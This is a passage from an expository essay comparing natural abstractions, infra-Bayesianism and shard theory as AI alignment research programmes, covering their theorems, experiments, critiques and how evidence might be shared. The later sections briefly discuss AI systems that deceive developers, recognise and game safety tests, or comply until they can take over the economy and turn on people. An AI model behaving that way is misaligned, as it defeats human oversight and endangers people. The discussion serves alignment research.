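To correct for this, they repeatedly shuffled the captions so that the captions no longer matched their pictures, and recalculated the scores each time. They set a threshold at the 95th percentile of the shuffled scores and counted only similarity above it. For example, if the real score is 0.5 and the threshold is 0.4, the corrected score is (0.5 − 0.4)/(1 − 0.4), or about 0.17.

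Before the correction, CKA scores rose with the language model's ability (a correlation of 0.86). Afterwards the correlation fell to 0.45, and Gröger and colleagues saw no systematic rise in the scores with model size. The correlation for the neighbour measure stayed near 0.85. They concluded that models' representations increasingly match in which items are close to each other but not in how close they are. They found the same pattern when they compared language models with models trained on video.

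Later work disputes parts of this conclusion. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, show that the correction itself can remove the evidence of overall convergence when researchers apply it to the best match between layers, and they conclude that the question remains open. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) adds that the two kinds of measure differ in what they compare, as well as in whether they cover a few neighbours or all the items, so a contrast between their results is hard to interpret.

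*Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) reports stronger evidence against the hypothesis, from language models with 1.5 billion to 72 billion parameters. Untrained models, whose settings are random, had an average CKA similarity of 0.864, compared with 0.612 for trained models. An untrained model has learned nothing about the world, so this similarity must come from the models' common design. Among trained models, the convergence was concentrated in the stages that process the input, and was strongest on hard problems, where the models' reasoning failed. These results are a good reason to distrust high CKA scores, but they do little to weaken the finding about neighbours, since those had matched between models of pictures and models of text.

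*Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) still calls the evidence for convergence "already overwhelming", though it notes that researchers disagree about what the models are converging to. A philosophical critique, *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026), warns that similarity scores may reflect chance correlations, and recommends studying how a model uses a representation to perform a task. The evidence so far supports the modest conclusion that capable models tend to group the same things together.

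### From convergence to natural latents

Wentworth and Lorell cite Huh's work as a sign that concepts converge in practice. It is weak evidence for their theory because the convergence could have other causes. Neural networks often share a design, and they learn from pictures that people took and text that people wrote. They could have picked up human concepts from this material even if those concepts were not natural.

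A failure to converge would not count strongly against the theory either, because the theorem concerns what information two minds have, not how they store it. One network might represent temperature as a single number while another spreads it over a thousand numbers in a complicated code. Their representations could look very different, although both contain the temperature.

A better test would use a simulated world in which researchers know the natural latents. They could train networks of different designs on it, without human text, and check whether each network represents those latents and discards most other detail. Wentworth proposed experiments much like this in 2021, but he first needed a practical way to calculate the abstractions in a simulation. Much of the theory began as an attempt to find one.

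### The 2023 review and Wentworth's replies

Chan, Lang and Jenner thought the programme was important but argued that its theorems supported few of its main claims. For instance, Wentworth had said it was more or less proved that distant information has small summaries, but the theorems did not address the size of the summaries. He agreed that he had overstated this.

They also objected that information theory ignores how hard information is to use. An encrypted message can contain all the information in the original and still be useless to someone without the key. Two minds could therefore have equivalent concepts in the theorem's sense without either being able to translate the other's. Wentworth accepted this objection completely and said it had become his main focus.

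Wentworth disagreed more with the reviewers about how to divide the world into parts. Suppose two particles are always close together, either both on the left of a box or both on the right. The position of either one reveals the side, so the side is redundant information. A physicist could instead describe the pair by its midpoint and the gap between the particles. Then only the midpoint reveals the side, so that information is no longer redundant. Wentworth replied that physical influences are local, which strongly favours dividing the world into separate regions of space. The reviewers were not convinced, because physicists find both descriptions useful.

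The reviewers' other main concern was the lack of experiments. Two years after announcing a project to test the hypothesis, Wentworth had published no major test of it. He answered that he ran experiments when they helped him find the right theory, and that he was not yet trying to produce evidence to persuade others. This approach gives other researchers little reason to change their plans, though it may be a sensible way to develop an idea.

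The reviewers also complained that several theorems applied only at infinite distance. A gear's rotation matters across a room but not in another galaxy, so useful abstractions must work at moderate distances. Wentworth agreed, and the error terms in the 2025 paper are a substantial improvement.

### The programme in 2026

Wentworth's *The Plan − 2025 Update* (2025) describes natural latents as a foothold and says that his and Lorell's main focus is now finding the next one. They study physical systems to see which summaries suit them, as with the gas. They also study trained networks to work out how patterns in the world come to be represented inside them, which they understand much less well.

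Several of the gaps they list are old. For example, they still lack a theory of how minds should represent natural latents, and they cannot yet derive the laws that connect high-level variables, such as the gas laws. Some readers doubt they are close. One compared them to the Aristotelians whom Francis Bacon criticised for jumping from a few examples to a general theory. Another argued that there is probably no single formula for good concepts, just as there is none for a strong economy.

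The field is also small. Shallow Review's *Natural abstractions*, an entry in an online survey of AI safety research, estimates that the field has the equivalent of one to ten full-time researchers. Gillen and Harwood's correction shows that outsiders check the mathematics, but few people are available to run the experiments.

### When a verdict could come

Wentworth's ultimate test is an "abstraction thermometer", a tool that would find the abstractions in any environment and display them in a standard form. The hypothesis would pass if the tool, when used on the real world, returned things that people recognise, such as trees and cars. For alignment, success would mean using such knowledge to find a suitable goal among an AI system's concepts and direct the system towards it.

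For now, Wentworth and Lorell value a result if it makes a general idea of abstraction precise and still holds when its conditions are only approximately true. They check their mathematics against ordinary physical systems. A shard theorist who wants to predict what a particular network will value might find such a result elegant but not immediately useful.

Evidence could count against each of the original three claims. Detailed simulations might show that distant information has no small summary, or different networks trained in the same world might rely on summaries that cannot be translated into one another. The thermometer might work but return nothing that people recognise. But the hypothesis is only that "a wide variety" of minds converge. Nobody has specified which minds, or how many exceptions would refute it, so a defender can treat almost any single failure as an exception.

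Researchers can find a mistake in a proof within weeks, and experiments in small simulated worlds might take months once they agree on how to identify a natural latent in a network. There is no such timetable for the thermometer. In 2021 Wentworth planned to spend at least six months on the project, and at the end of 2025 he and Lorell were still looking for the next piece of the theory.

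## What does infra-Bayesianism claim, and what would count as evidence for it?

Infra-Bayesianism is about a single mind in a world too complicated for it to describe with complete accuracy, whereas Wentworth and Lorell's main theorem is about two minds that make the same predictions. Vanessa Kosoy, a mathematician now at the Technion in Israel, and Alex Appel, who writes online as Diffractor, presented the theory in *Introduction To The Infra-Bayesianism Sequence* (2020). The theory changes what a hypothesis is and how an agent uses hypotheses to choose an action.

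Infra-Bayesianism is part of a larger programme, described in *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* (Kosoy, 2023), that aims to develop a general mathematical theory of intelligent agents. Researchers could then model an AI design and prove that it is aligned in that model. They would still have to check that the model's assumptions hold in the real system, just as a provably secure protocol doesn't protect someone who uses her birthday as a password. But Kosoy thinks it is much better to depend on a few explicit assumptions than on many rules of thumb, any of which might be wrong.

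### The misspecification problem

Savage's guarantee that a Bayesian learner will eventually find the truth applies only if the true hypothesis is among those the learner considers. If it isn't, the learner is misspecified.

An AI system in the real world will almost certainly be misspecified, because the world is far more complex than the system and contains both the system itself and other agents. If Ann predicts Bob by simulating him, and Bob predicts Ann by simulating her, neither simulation ever finishes. Brittany Gelb explains in *What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment* (2025) that a longer list of hypotheses doesn't solve the problem, because a learner that takes every conceivable world seriously can't learn anything.

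A learner that does well in every world on its list can still do badly in a world that isn't on it. *Performance guarantees in classical learning theory and infra-Bayesianism* (2023), a critical assessment by a trainee in alignment research, gives an example. An agent can choose a good action or a bad one, and after each choice it observes a 0 or a 1. Every world on its list is a bandit problem, in which the chance of a 1 depends only on the latest action. The agent chooses the bad action for as long as the observations alternate between 0 and 1, and the good action forever after. This rule does little harm in a bandit problem, because the pattern usually breaks early. Even if 0 and 1 are equally likely, the chance that ten observations match it is about one in a thousand. But in a world where the observations always alternate, the agent chooses the bad action forever.

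Nobody would deliberately build such an agent, and the assessment concedes that the example seems contrived, but it still refutes the claim that good performance on the list guarantees good performance elsewhere. The assessment also describes an agent that makes the best possible use of its hypotheses and still fails. The agent sees a message in Morse code promising a large reward if it keeps choosing the bad action for a while. It obeys, no reward comes, and another message appears with a new promise. With certain starting beliefs, the agent keeps obeying for a substantial part of its life.

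It is less clear how often misspecification does harm in practice. Vinayak Pathak, a computer scientist who has worked with Kosoy, accepts that a learner can't simulate anything more complex than itself, but is unsure when learning requires an exact simulation. For instance, a gambler can learn how often a slot machine pays out without knowing how it works.

### Hypotheses that leave something open

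Kosoy and Appel address this problem by letting a hypothesis describe only part of the world. For example, "every second bit is a 0" is a useful hypothesis about a string of bits, even though it leaves the other bits open. Mathematically, such a hypothesis is the set of all probability distributions that fit the description. The set is convex, meaning that any mixture of two of its distributions is also in the set.

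*Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits* (Kosoy, 2024) illustrates the idea with a puzzle by Daniel Ellsberg. One urn holds 50 red and 50 black balls, and another holds 100 red and black balls in an unknown mix. People usually value a bet that pays $100 less if it is on the second urn, whichever colour they bet on. No single probability of drawing red explains this, because if red is less likely than one half, black must be more likely. A range of probabilities can explain it. If the chance of drawing red from the second urn is somewhere between 0.4 and 0.6, a bet on either colour is worth at least $40, compared with $50 for the first urn.

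Valuing a bet at the least it could be worth is an instance of the worst-case rule. For each action a, the agent finds the lowest expected reward that any distribution P in its set K allows, and it chooses the action for which this figure is highest:

maxₐ min_{P ∈ K} E_P[reward from a].

Suppose an agent can choose a safe option worth 0.45 or a risky option that succeeds at a rate between 0.4 and 0.7, where a success is worth 1. In the worst case, the risky option is worth 0.4, so the agent takes the safe one. A Bayesian who thinks every rate in the range is equally likely expects 0.55 from the risky option and takes it.

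If the rate is fixed, the Bayesian's choice seems sensible, since she can try the risky option for a while and switch if it does badly. But if the rate changes from round to round, perhaps because a rival is watching her choices, her past successes are a poor guide to the next round, and the worst-case rule makes more sense.

The agent must also update its beliefs without abandoning a good plan. Kosoy and Appel give the example of an agent that sees a coin flip and then says "heads" or "tails", in one of two possible worlds. In the first, it earns 1 for naming the side that came up and 0 otherwise. In the second, it earns 0.5 if the coin lands tails, whatever it says. If the coin lands heads, it earns 1 for saying "tails" and 0 for saying "heads". The best plan is to say "tails" every time, which has an expected value of 0.5 in the first world and 0.75 in the second. Naming the correct side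 every time has an expected value of 1 in the first world but only 0.25 in the second.

If the coin lands heads, an agent that considers only what can still happen has no reason to prefer either answer, since each earns 1 in one world and 0 in the other. The infra-Bayesian update avoids this by retaining the expected value from the branch that did not happen. If the coin had landed tails, the plan would have earned 1 in the first world and 0.5 in the second. Multiplied by the one-half chance of tails, these become 0.5 and 0.25. With these amounts included, saying "tails" guarantees 0.5 and saying "heads" guarantees only 0.25, so the agent keeps to its plan. The economists Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler had already described an equivalent rule in different mathematical language.

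### What a regret bound promises

Regret measures how much an agent loses by having to learn. In this theory, its regret after T rounds is

T × V* − expected total reward,

where V* is the highest reward per round that it could have guaranteed if it had known the true hypothesis from the start. With the risky and safe options above, V* is 0.45, so the benchmark for 1,000 rounds is 450. If the risky option's rate is 0.4 throughout, an agent that always takes it earns about 400 and has a regret of 50. An agent that always takes the safe option has no regret.

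That agent would still have no regret if the risky option's rate had been 0.7 throughout, although it could have earned 700. Its ordinary regret, which compares it with the best action in the actual world, would be 250. Kosoy accepts the weaker notion, by which the agent has no regret, in order to assume less about the world.

A regret bound is a limit on the agent's total regret that holds whichever hypothesis is true and whatever the world does within that hypothesis. The best bounds in this field grow roughly with the square root of T, the number of rounds. If the bound is 10√T, total regret is at most 1,000 after 10,000 rounds, or 0.1 per round. After a million rounds it is at most 10,000, or 0.01 per round. The average regret per round shrinks towards zero, which is what it means for the agent to learn.

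The agent can also learn that the world is better than it had to assume. Suppose its list includes a second hypothesis, that the risky option's rate never falls below 0.5. If this is true, an agent with low regret on both hypotheses must eventually average at least about 0.5 per round, which is more than the safe option yields. In *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making*, Appel and Kosoy (2025) make the general point that an agent with low regret on every hypothesis in its list does at least about as well as the most favourable true hypothesis guarantees.

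### The main theorems

In her 2024 thesis, Kosoy proved a square-root bound for a large family of bandit problems. In one of her examples, a computer sets the timing of a city's traffic lights each day. Residents of one neighbourhood make a steady average number of leisure trips, but nobody can predict how the trips will split between the beach and the cinema. A hypothesis therefore fixes the average total and leaves the split open. The computer eventually does about as well as if it had known that average and planned for the worst split.

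The theorem requires the computer to have a rule for scoring each outcome and to observe the outcome itself as well as the score. What a hypothesis allows must also depend on the action in a way described by linear equations. The bound gets worse as the number of unknown quantities grows and when the problem's geometry is awkward.

Appel and Kosoy then studied a much wider class of decisions and asked which sets of hypotheses an agent can learn, meaning that its regret grows no faster than T raised to some fixed power less than 1. The answer depends on roughly how much reward the agent can lose because of hypotheses that its observations barely distinguish from its current beliefs. The agent can learn if this potential loss falls fast enough as its observations become more precise, and if it can also make good enough forecasts. If the loss falls too slowly, no algorithm can keep regret within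 that limit.

The algorithm makes its forecasts using a simulated betting market. Each hypothesis has a bettor that profits whenever the hypothesis is true and the forecast contradicts it. Another bettor profits when the forecast is too optimistic about rewards. The algorithm sets its forecasts so that the bettors' total wealth never changes. No bettor can keep winning forever, so these errors must stay small overall.

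With this method, they improved Kosoy's bandit bound, which now grows in proportion to the number of dimensions needed to describe a hypothesis rather than to its square. For reinforcement learning, in which an agent's actions affect the situations it faces later, they obtained a bound that grows with the square root of the number of episodes, T. The best earlier bound grew with T^(2/3). Leaving aside other factors, after a million episodes the new bound is 1,000 and the earlier one is 10,000. The result covers worlds with finitely many states and actions, in which every episode starts afresh.

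The fresh start matters because these theorems do not cover *traps*, which are mistakes an agent can never undo. Suppose one of two doors leads to permanent reward and the other to permanent loss, and nothing indicates which is which. No agent can guarantee low regret, because it has to choose a door before it can learn anything. According to the 2023 assessment, neither classical nor infra-Bayesian theory has a good account of what to do in such a world. This is a serious gap for alignment because the disasters researchers most want to prevent are permanent.

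The same assessment called the infra-Bayesian guarantees "pretty weak" overall, but said the theory might bring researchers closer to good ones. Its point about traps still stands, though it predates the 2024 and 2025 theorems, which clearly improve on the results it covered.

### Is the worst-case rule too cautious?

*Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) used the first working infra-Bayesian reinforcement learning agent to measure how much an agent can miss by planning for the worst. The agent chose repeatedly between two slot machines, one paying out 70 per cent of the time and the other 30 per cent. In a risky world, but not in a safe one, the better machine also had a small chance of causing a loss of 1,000. The infra-Bayesian agent did not assign a probability to being in a risky world and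 prepared for both possibilities. Aryal and colleagues compared it with Bayesian agents that did assign a probability, and scored all of them by ordinary regret.

| Share of risky worlds | Agent | Median regret | Catastrophe rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | Infra-Bayesian | 9.6 | 4% |
| 99% | Bayesian, expects 99% | 9.6 | 4% |
| 99% | Bayesian, expects 1% | 609.6 | 65% |
| 1% | Infra-Bayesian | 39.6 | 0% |
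| 1% | Bayesian, expects 1% | 0.4 | 1.5% |

The infra-Bayesian agent matched a well-informed Bayesian in dangerous conditions and did far better than a badly misinformed one. In mostly safe conditions, its median regret was about a hundred times the Bayesian's. Each choice of the worse machine in a safe world adds 0.4 to regret, so a regret of 39.6 amounts to choosing it 99 times.

Defenders reply that the agent assumes the worst only about what its hypotheses leave open. It can still give probabilities to the hypotheses and learn which of them are true. If "this world is safe" were a separate hypothesis, the agent could come to believe it and use the better machine. But it could find out only by playing the machine that might ruin it, and a misleading initial probability is what caused the Bayesian's losses. The theory describes how to act once the designers have decided which uncertainties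 should get probabilities, and that decision largely determines how cautious the agent will be.

Aryal and colleagues ran another experiment that is a weaker test of the worst-case rule. One machine's success rate was between 0.3 and 0.7 and the other's was between 0.4 and 0.8, and the infra-Bayesian agent chose the second. They acknowledge that a Bayesian with a uniform belief over the two ranges would also have chosen it.

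### How much computation does it take?

A regret bound is of little use if the agent takes too long to compute its next action, and the 2024 and 2025 papers leave this problem open. *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits* (Kosoy and Pathak, 2026) gives the first polynomial-time algorithm with a square-root regret bound, up to logarithmic factors. Polynomial time means that the running time grows at a manageable rate with the size of the problem and the number of rounds.

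The algorithm works only when the possible actions form a ball (a solid sphere in any number of dimensions) and the possible outcomes do too. The rewards and the hypotheses' constraints must also be linear, and the constraints must not be too close to tangent to the ball of outcomes.

Small changes make the problem NP-hard, which means that no algorithm can always solve it in polynomial time unless P equals NP. One change is to replace the ball of outcomes with a simplex, the generalisation of a triangle. That is worrying because the probabilities of a finite list of outcomes naturally form a simplex. Another is to give the set of actions flat faces. In these cases, finding the best action is hard even when the true hypothesis is known. Kosoy and Pathak also construct a problem in which finding the best action is easy but learning is still hard.

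The main alternative, *agnostic* learning, has similar difficulties. Researchers who use it assume nothing about the world and require only that the agent do nearly as well as the best of a given set of strategies. In reinforcement learning, this usually takes an impractical amount of data, so the hardness results are not a reason to prefer agnostic learning. They do suggest that a practical infra-Bayesian agent will need hypotheses with a special structure, and nobody yet knows whether such hypotheses can describe the real world well enough.

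### How far is the theory from trained systems?

Today's most capable AI systems are large neural networks, and their developers did not design them to follow the worst-case rule. Aryal and colleagues' agent handles only small problems in which the situation never changes between rounds.

One reply in the discussion of *My take on Vanessa Kosoy's take on AGI safety* is that any real learning algorithm must eventually have low regret relative to some natural set of starting beliefs. Neural networks trained by reinforcement learning should therefore reach low regret too, although researchers can't yet say what those beliefs are or how fast the regret falls. Kosoy similarly thinks it plausible that networks such as transformers, which current language models use, already learn in roughly the way her theory requires. She gives this line of work low priority, partly because many academics already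 study it and partly because a breakthrough might make AI more powerful before it is safe.

The reply is reasonable, but for now it is mostly a hope. Until somebody identifies a particular network's starting beliefs, a regret bound won't help its developers predict what it will do. Kosoy also argues that a theory can be useful before anyone calculates with it, just as the concepts of heat and work help someone designing an engine. This seems right, but that kind of benefit is hard to measure.

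### When a verdict could come

Kosoy and Appel largely judge success by proving theorems that meet requirements they stated beforehand. In 2020 they wanted an update rule that makes an agent stick to its plans, and a definition of a hypothesis under which any two distinct hypotheses differ in some way that matters. They also wanted the theory to cover worlds that respond to an agent's policy as well as its actions. In Newcomb's problem, for example, a predictor puts money in a closed box only if it expects the agent to leave a second box behind. Kosoy counts the update rule and the treatment of such problems among the results so far.

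The 2023 agenda also calls for a set of starting beliefs that favours simple hypotheses and is rich enough to describe the real world. An agent with these beliefs should be able to find a good policy for each hypothesis in a reasonable time, and to learn with a good regret bound if there are no traps. Nobody has found such a set. Kosoy described the bandit theorem as "solidifying our confidence that infra-Bayesianism is a viable approach", so she treats a partial result as evidence for the whole programme.

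In all the bandit theorems, a known reward function scores each outcome on a single scale. But Kosoy judges her own programme by whether the theory is rich, fits well with other bodies of knowledge, explains things and proves useful in practice, and she has no formula for combining these criteria into one score.

Failure is harder to define. A proof that no set of starting beliefs can meet all the requirements would severely weaken the case for infra-Bayesianism, and so would a simpler theory that solved the same problems. A single hardness result rules out one version of the theory, but its supporters can look for another special case. They have not said how many such results would persuade them to stop.

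As with natural latents, a single proof takes little time to check, and new ones are becoming easier to find. When Kosoy and Pathak gave their notes to OpenAI's model GPT-6 Astra, it improved their bound from one that grew with T^(2/3) to one that grew with √T. The larger problems have taken years. The 2023 agenda listed the extension from bandits to reinforcement learning and the amount of computation required as open questions, and partial answers came in 2025 and 2026. Kosoy wrote in 2023 that most of the work still lay ahead. She was fairly optimistic that the agenda would lead to a solution to alignment, but much less sure that the solution would arrive in time.

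## Do the three frameworks have any evidence in common?

In 2025 Appel and Kosoy proved a better regret bound for reinforcement learning, and Wentworth and Lorell proved that two minds that make the same predictions can translate a natural latent. A shard theorist could accept both proofs without changing her work, because neither theorem makes it more or less likely that rewards build values. The mouse's trips to the cheese are also not evidence for or against Appel and Kosoy's bound.

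In Zollman's model, by contrast, every result about the new drug changes the beliefs of everyone who hears it. But pooling evidence depends on five conditions that can fail separately, so the three frameworks may still have some evidence in common.

### Testing the five conditions

No framework yet offers a complete procedure for aligning an AI system, so a developer who hears good news about natural abstractions has nothing to adopt, whereas a doctor who hears good news about a drug can prescribe it the next morning. *Shard Theory*, a collection of essays by Pope, Turner and colleagues (2022), includes Turner's sketch of how to train an AI that values diamonds. *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* sketches Physicalist Superimitation, a hypothetical protocol by which an AI would learn its user's values and act on them, but Kosoy says in *AI Alignment Metastrategy* (2023) that the protocol isn't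 yet detailed enough to implement. For now, researchers can only choose how to spend their own time, and someone who trains networks can't quickly switch to proving regret bounds.

The frameworks have more in common when it comes to observations. A shard theorist and a learning theorist would agree on how often the mouse reached the cheese, and that a computer-checked proof is correct. But they could agree on everything a system did and still disagree about whether it is aligned, which is the question that interests them most. Kosoy points out that a system can behave well because it is deceiving its developers, or because its reasoning, though very different from what they expect, happens to give good results in the tests.

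This disagreement also affects likelihoods. Suppose Ann thinks an aligned model would pass a safety test 99 per cent of the time and a misaligned one 50 per cent. Bob agrees about the aligned model but thinks a misaligned one would usually recognise the test and pass it 97 per cent of the time. If a model passes ten independent tests, Ann's odds that it is aligned rise by a factor of about 926, and Bob's by a factor of about 1.2. Kosoy's position is close to Bob's. She imagines AI systems that go along with people's wishes only because they know people still have power over them, then turn on people after taking over the economy.

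More often, a framework doesn't imply any probability for another framework's results. Shard theory doesn't imply anything about how fast regret should grow, so a regret bound doesn't change a shard theorist's beliefs, just as Carol's uninformative signals don't change hers.

Shared values are even weaker as a common measure. All three groups want AI systems that are good for people, but they can't use this aim to grade a result today. Kosoy has complained that the field has "too much hand-waving and philosophizing and too little hard math", and she decided to write top-level posts almost only when she had substantial new mathematics. One reader of Wentworth's work, by contrast, found it hard to connect the mathematics to anything real and wanted to see it identify the abstractions an actual language model uses. Shard theorists have experiments on actual networks, but a critic wanted them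 to define words like "motivations".

Within each framework, researchers get quick feedback on at least the small questions, but feedback on the question the frameworks share is slow. Kosoy's preferred strategy deliberately postpones that feedback. She would stop as much work on AI capabilities as possible and develop the theory until researchers could propose alignment methods with high confidence. They would then run tests designed to do little harm if the theory was wrong, and return to the theory if the tests revealed problems. In one discussion, she thought it more likely than not that researchers had more than 15 years left, but if she is wrong, her programme may never reach its first test.

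The frameworks differ in other ways that make their results hard to pool.

| | Shard theory | Natural abstractions | Infra-Bayesianism |
|---|---|---|---|
| What is studied | How rewards give a learner its values | Which summaries of the world different minds share | How an agent should learn when it can't fully describe its world |
| Typical result | An experiment on a trained network | A theorem about latent variables | A regret bound, or a proof that a problem is too hard to compute |
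| What would count as failure | A full record of the rewards doesn't help to predict the values | Minds trained in the same world use concepts that nobody can translate | No learnable set of starting beliefs can describe the real world |
| Time to a verdict | Weeks for small networks, unknown for very capable systems | Weeks for a proof, unknown for the "thermometer" | Weeks for a proof, years for the whole theory |
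| Who can judge it | People who train and examine networks | Mathematicians, and people who examine networks | Specialists in learning theory |

The last row may be the most awkward for a community that wants to pool results. Kosoy admits that few people follow her proofs, even though anyone with the right background could. Appel wrote exercises so that others could work out much of the theory themselves, but he received little feedback because people had to work through them all before giving any. A shard theorist who can't follow a proof must trust a specialist, and most of the specialists work within the framework whose progress they are judging.

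### What the researchers have asked of one another

Kosoy has commented on Wentworth's work several times, and her requests show what would persuade her. When he wrote that the core theory of natural abstractions was 80 per cent settled, she replied that it lacked a major piece, a proof that abstraction is essential to learning. She wanted him to show that a learner can learn from a reasonable amount of data if it builds its hypotheses out of abstractions, and that it can't if he removes any important part of his definition of abstraction. Commenting later on the 2023 review by Chan, Lang and Jenner, she similarly argued that researchers need to look at the process of learning if the claim is that all minds learn the same abstractions.

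Learning theorists compare algorithms by how much data they need, so the theorem she was asking for would let her judge Wentworth's definition by a standard she already uses.

*A Solomonoff Inductor Walks Into a Bar*, a post from the natural abstractions programme, restates the theory of natural latents in terms of the lengths of computer programs instead of probabilities. Kosoy wrote in a review that this made her more inclined to think that natural latents were useful for the foundations of agent theory. Before, she had suspected that they might only reflect too much attention to one kind of statistical model. She asked for a rigorous example and suggested running a program on several long random strings and treating the outputs as the data. The program is what the outputs have in common, so it should be a natural latent. She also wondered whether the result would carry over to a measure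 of complexity that she had recently invented.

This is close to what happens in a network model, since one researcher published a result and another revised her opinion. But Kosoy revised her opinion of a mathematical concept, which is different from accepting the claim that real minds converge on the same concepts.

Wentworth in turn reviewed a draft of *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda*, and *AI Alignment Metastrategy* cites an article of his on why alignment is hard to measure. His aim is also similar to Kosoy's. AXRP's *Natural Abstractions with John Wentworth* (2022) describes his plan to understand agency through natural abstractions, with bacteria and financial markets among the examples.

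Shard theory is connected to Wentworth's work mainly through people. Udell (2022) summarised the theory in *Shard Theory: An Overview* while working under Wentworth in a training programme for alignment researchers, with feedback from Pope and Turner. Wentworth could have helped Udell state the theory clearly without using it or its results in his own research. Udell writes that researchers could immediately test some of the theory's confident predictions on existing systems.

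### Rivals, parts of one solution, or neither

One argument for regarding the frameworks as rivals is that they are all about the same object. A trained AI system will behave as if it wants something, and it can't be both a loose collection of influences and an agent with one fixed goal. Researchers also have to choose how to spend their time, and work on regret bounds leaves less of it for training networks. Kosoy's strategy of developing the theory first is hard to reconcile with learning about alignment by experimenting on ever more capable systems.

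Some of the apparent conflicts are not real, however. The mouse's failures to reach the cheese are compatible with both theories. They are not evidence against Kosoy's suggestion that trained networks already learn in roughly the way her theory requires, because a regret bound applies to an agent that continues to learn from its rewards, and Mini and colleagues tested the mouse after its training had ended.

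A more promising conflict is about what values are. In reply to a pessimistic essay about alignment, Kosoy argued that "agents" and "values" are natural concepts, so it shouldn't be very complicated to tell an AI to find another agent and work out what it values. Wentworth is less sure about values themselves, but has put the chance that the things people care about are natural abstractions, and that the wider hypothesis is true, at 85 per cent or more. If shard theory is right, a person's values are many separate influences that depend on accidents of their history, and an AI might find them hard to summarise. Evidence for shard theory in humans could then be a reason to doubt that Physicalist Superimitation would work. Kosoy could answer that "having values" can be a simple concept even if each person's values are complicated, but she and a shard theorist would at least be arguing about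 the same thing.

The three frameworks might be parts of one solution. Suppose developers want an AI to look after a forest. Shard theory might help them choose rewards that make it care about trees, natural abstractions might help them check that its concept of a tree matches theirs, and infra-Bayesianism might help it act sensibly when it can't predict the weather. In *The Plan − 2023 Version*, Wentworth explains that he has concentrated on abstraction because he looks for "robust bottlenecks", problems that come up on many different paths to a goal. If abstraction is such a bottleneck, researchers in the other two frameworks will need his results.

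Kosoy has described an idea that could join two of the frameworks: training a network to predict its surroundings while also fitting a partial description of them, with just enough detail for the things people care about to be well defined. Infra-Bayesian hypotheses are partial descriptions of this kind, and a theory of natural latents might help researchers decide what to include in them.

In a bandit problem, poor results from an option are a reason to leave it, but if the frameworks are parts of one solution, poor results from one may be a reason to join it, as long as it can still be improved. Suppose the solution works only if all three parts do, and their independent chances of success are 0.8, 0.5 and 0.2. The chance that the whole solution works is then 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.2, or 8 per cent. Suppose also that another year of work on any part would raise its chance by 0.1. Spending the year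 on the strongest part would raise the total to 9 per cent, while spending it on the weakest would raise it to 12 per cent.

The parts don't yet fit together. The translation theorem assumes that each mind has a single probability distribution, but an infra-Bayesian agent uses sets of them. The bandit theorems start from a known reward function, but shard theorists expect a learner to have many values that partly conflict. A critic complained that shard theorists were ignoring the most interesting question, how a rational agent emerges from a collection of shards. Turner replied that he had once written about this in some detail but got stuck before getting beyond the theory's basics.

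There is also a good argument that the frameworks answer unrelated questions. Shard theory describes how learning systems actually acquire values, while infra-Bayesianism is largely about how an ideal agent should learn and choose. On this view, the natural abstractions theorems concern a third subject, when two descriptions carry the same information. A discovery about how learning systems acquire values needn't affect a theory of ideal agents, just as people's mistakes in arithmetic don't refute arithmetic. When someone suggested that infra-Bayesianism might end up as a change to how language-model agents are trained, Kosoy answered that she didn't usually see a safer language-model agent as a viable route to alignment.

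This argument fits most of the results so far. It doesn't fit Kosoy's exchanges with Wentworth, which would make little sense if their questions were unrelated. The frameworks are probably best seen as possible parts of a solution, though nobody has worked out how they connect. They compete for researchers and disagree about a few specific claims, but they shouldn't be compared the way a doctor compares two drugs.

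### Candidates for a common measure

The obvious common measure is whether a very capable AI turns out to be aligned. Researchers in all three frameworks care about the answer. But that answer will come late, and perhaps only once, since a bad enough failure would leave nobody to try again.

One outcome would also provide little evidence about any single framework. Suppose developers think an AI has a 50 per cent chance of being aligned if they ignore shard theory and a 90 per cent chance if they use it and it is right. If they use it and the AI is aligned, the odds that shard theory is right rise by a factor of only 0.9/0.5, or 1.8. If they also used a method from each of the other frameworks, they would have trouble telling which had helped. They might not even know whether they had succeeded, because in Kosoy's scenario the AI systems behave well until they no longer need people.

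Today's models are available much sooner, and researchers can examine them as often as they like. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, wants a theory of how training shapes models so that developers could forecast when one was likely to start scheming and intervene during training, instead of waiting to evaluate the finished model. Shard theorists want almost exactly this kind of theory. Kosoy also sees a use for it, although she distrusts good behaviour as evidence. She argues that researchers could predict some of a network's inner properties if they knew which starting beliefs deep learning in effect relies on. For example, if they knew that a network favours simple explanations and trained it on a million days of sunsets, they could be sure it wouldn't confidently predict that the sun would fail to set tomorrow.

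The internals of current models are therefore the best shared evidence at present, but they don't provide a shared measure of success. Researchers could train a network in a simulated world and record everything that happened. A shard theorist would want to predict what the network pursued, Wentworth would want to know which summaries of the world it stored, and Kosoy would want to know how much reward it lost while learning. All three could use the same data, but each could succeed or fail independently. Kosoy also argues that nobody can be sure a tool for reading a network's motives works unless it has a theory behind it or can be checked against another reliable measurement.

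Everyone accepts a correct proof, but theorems wouldn't help to compare shard theory with the other two frameworks, because shard theorists have hardly any. Counting theorems wouldn't help to compare the other two with each other either, since one important theorem can matter more than a hundred routine ones.

Votes, citations and funding put all research on a common scale of sorts. Most work on the three frameworks appears on two linked websites, LessWrong and the Alignment Forum, where readers vote on each post. The votes mostly measure how many people read a post and liked it. On Kosoy's profile page, her question about which skincare products are evidence-based has 120 points, her announcement of the 2025 paper with Appel has 77, and another technical paper from that year has 30. Her 2021 essay has 114 points, while the two posts that contain its proofs have 9 each, even though the essay's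 mathematical claims depend on them.

Even the votes aren't entirely comparable, because the main essay on shard theory has 74 points on the Alignment Forum, a smaller site for specialists, while *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* has 144 on LessWrong. One critic of shard theory said that writers in this community get more credit for reinventing an idea under a new name than for pointing to existing research. Citations and grants have a similar weakness, since they reflect which work people noticed or expected to succeed. If researchers also follow popularity, as in De Langhe and Greiff's model, an early lead in votes could grow regardless of the work's quality.

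### What changes when AI can prove theorems

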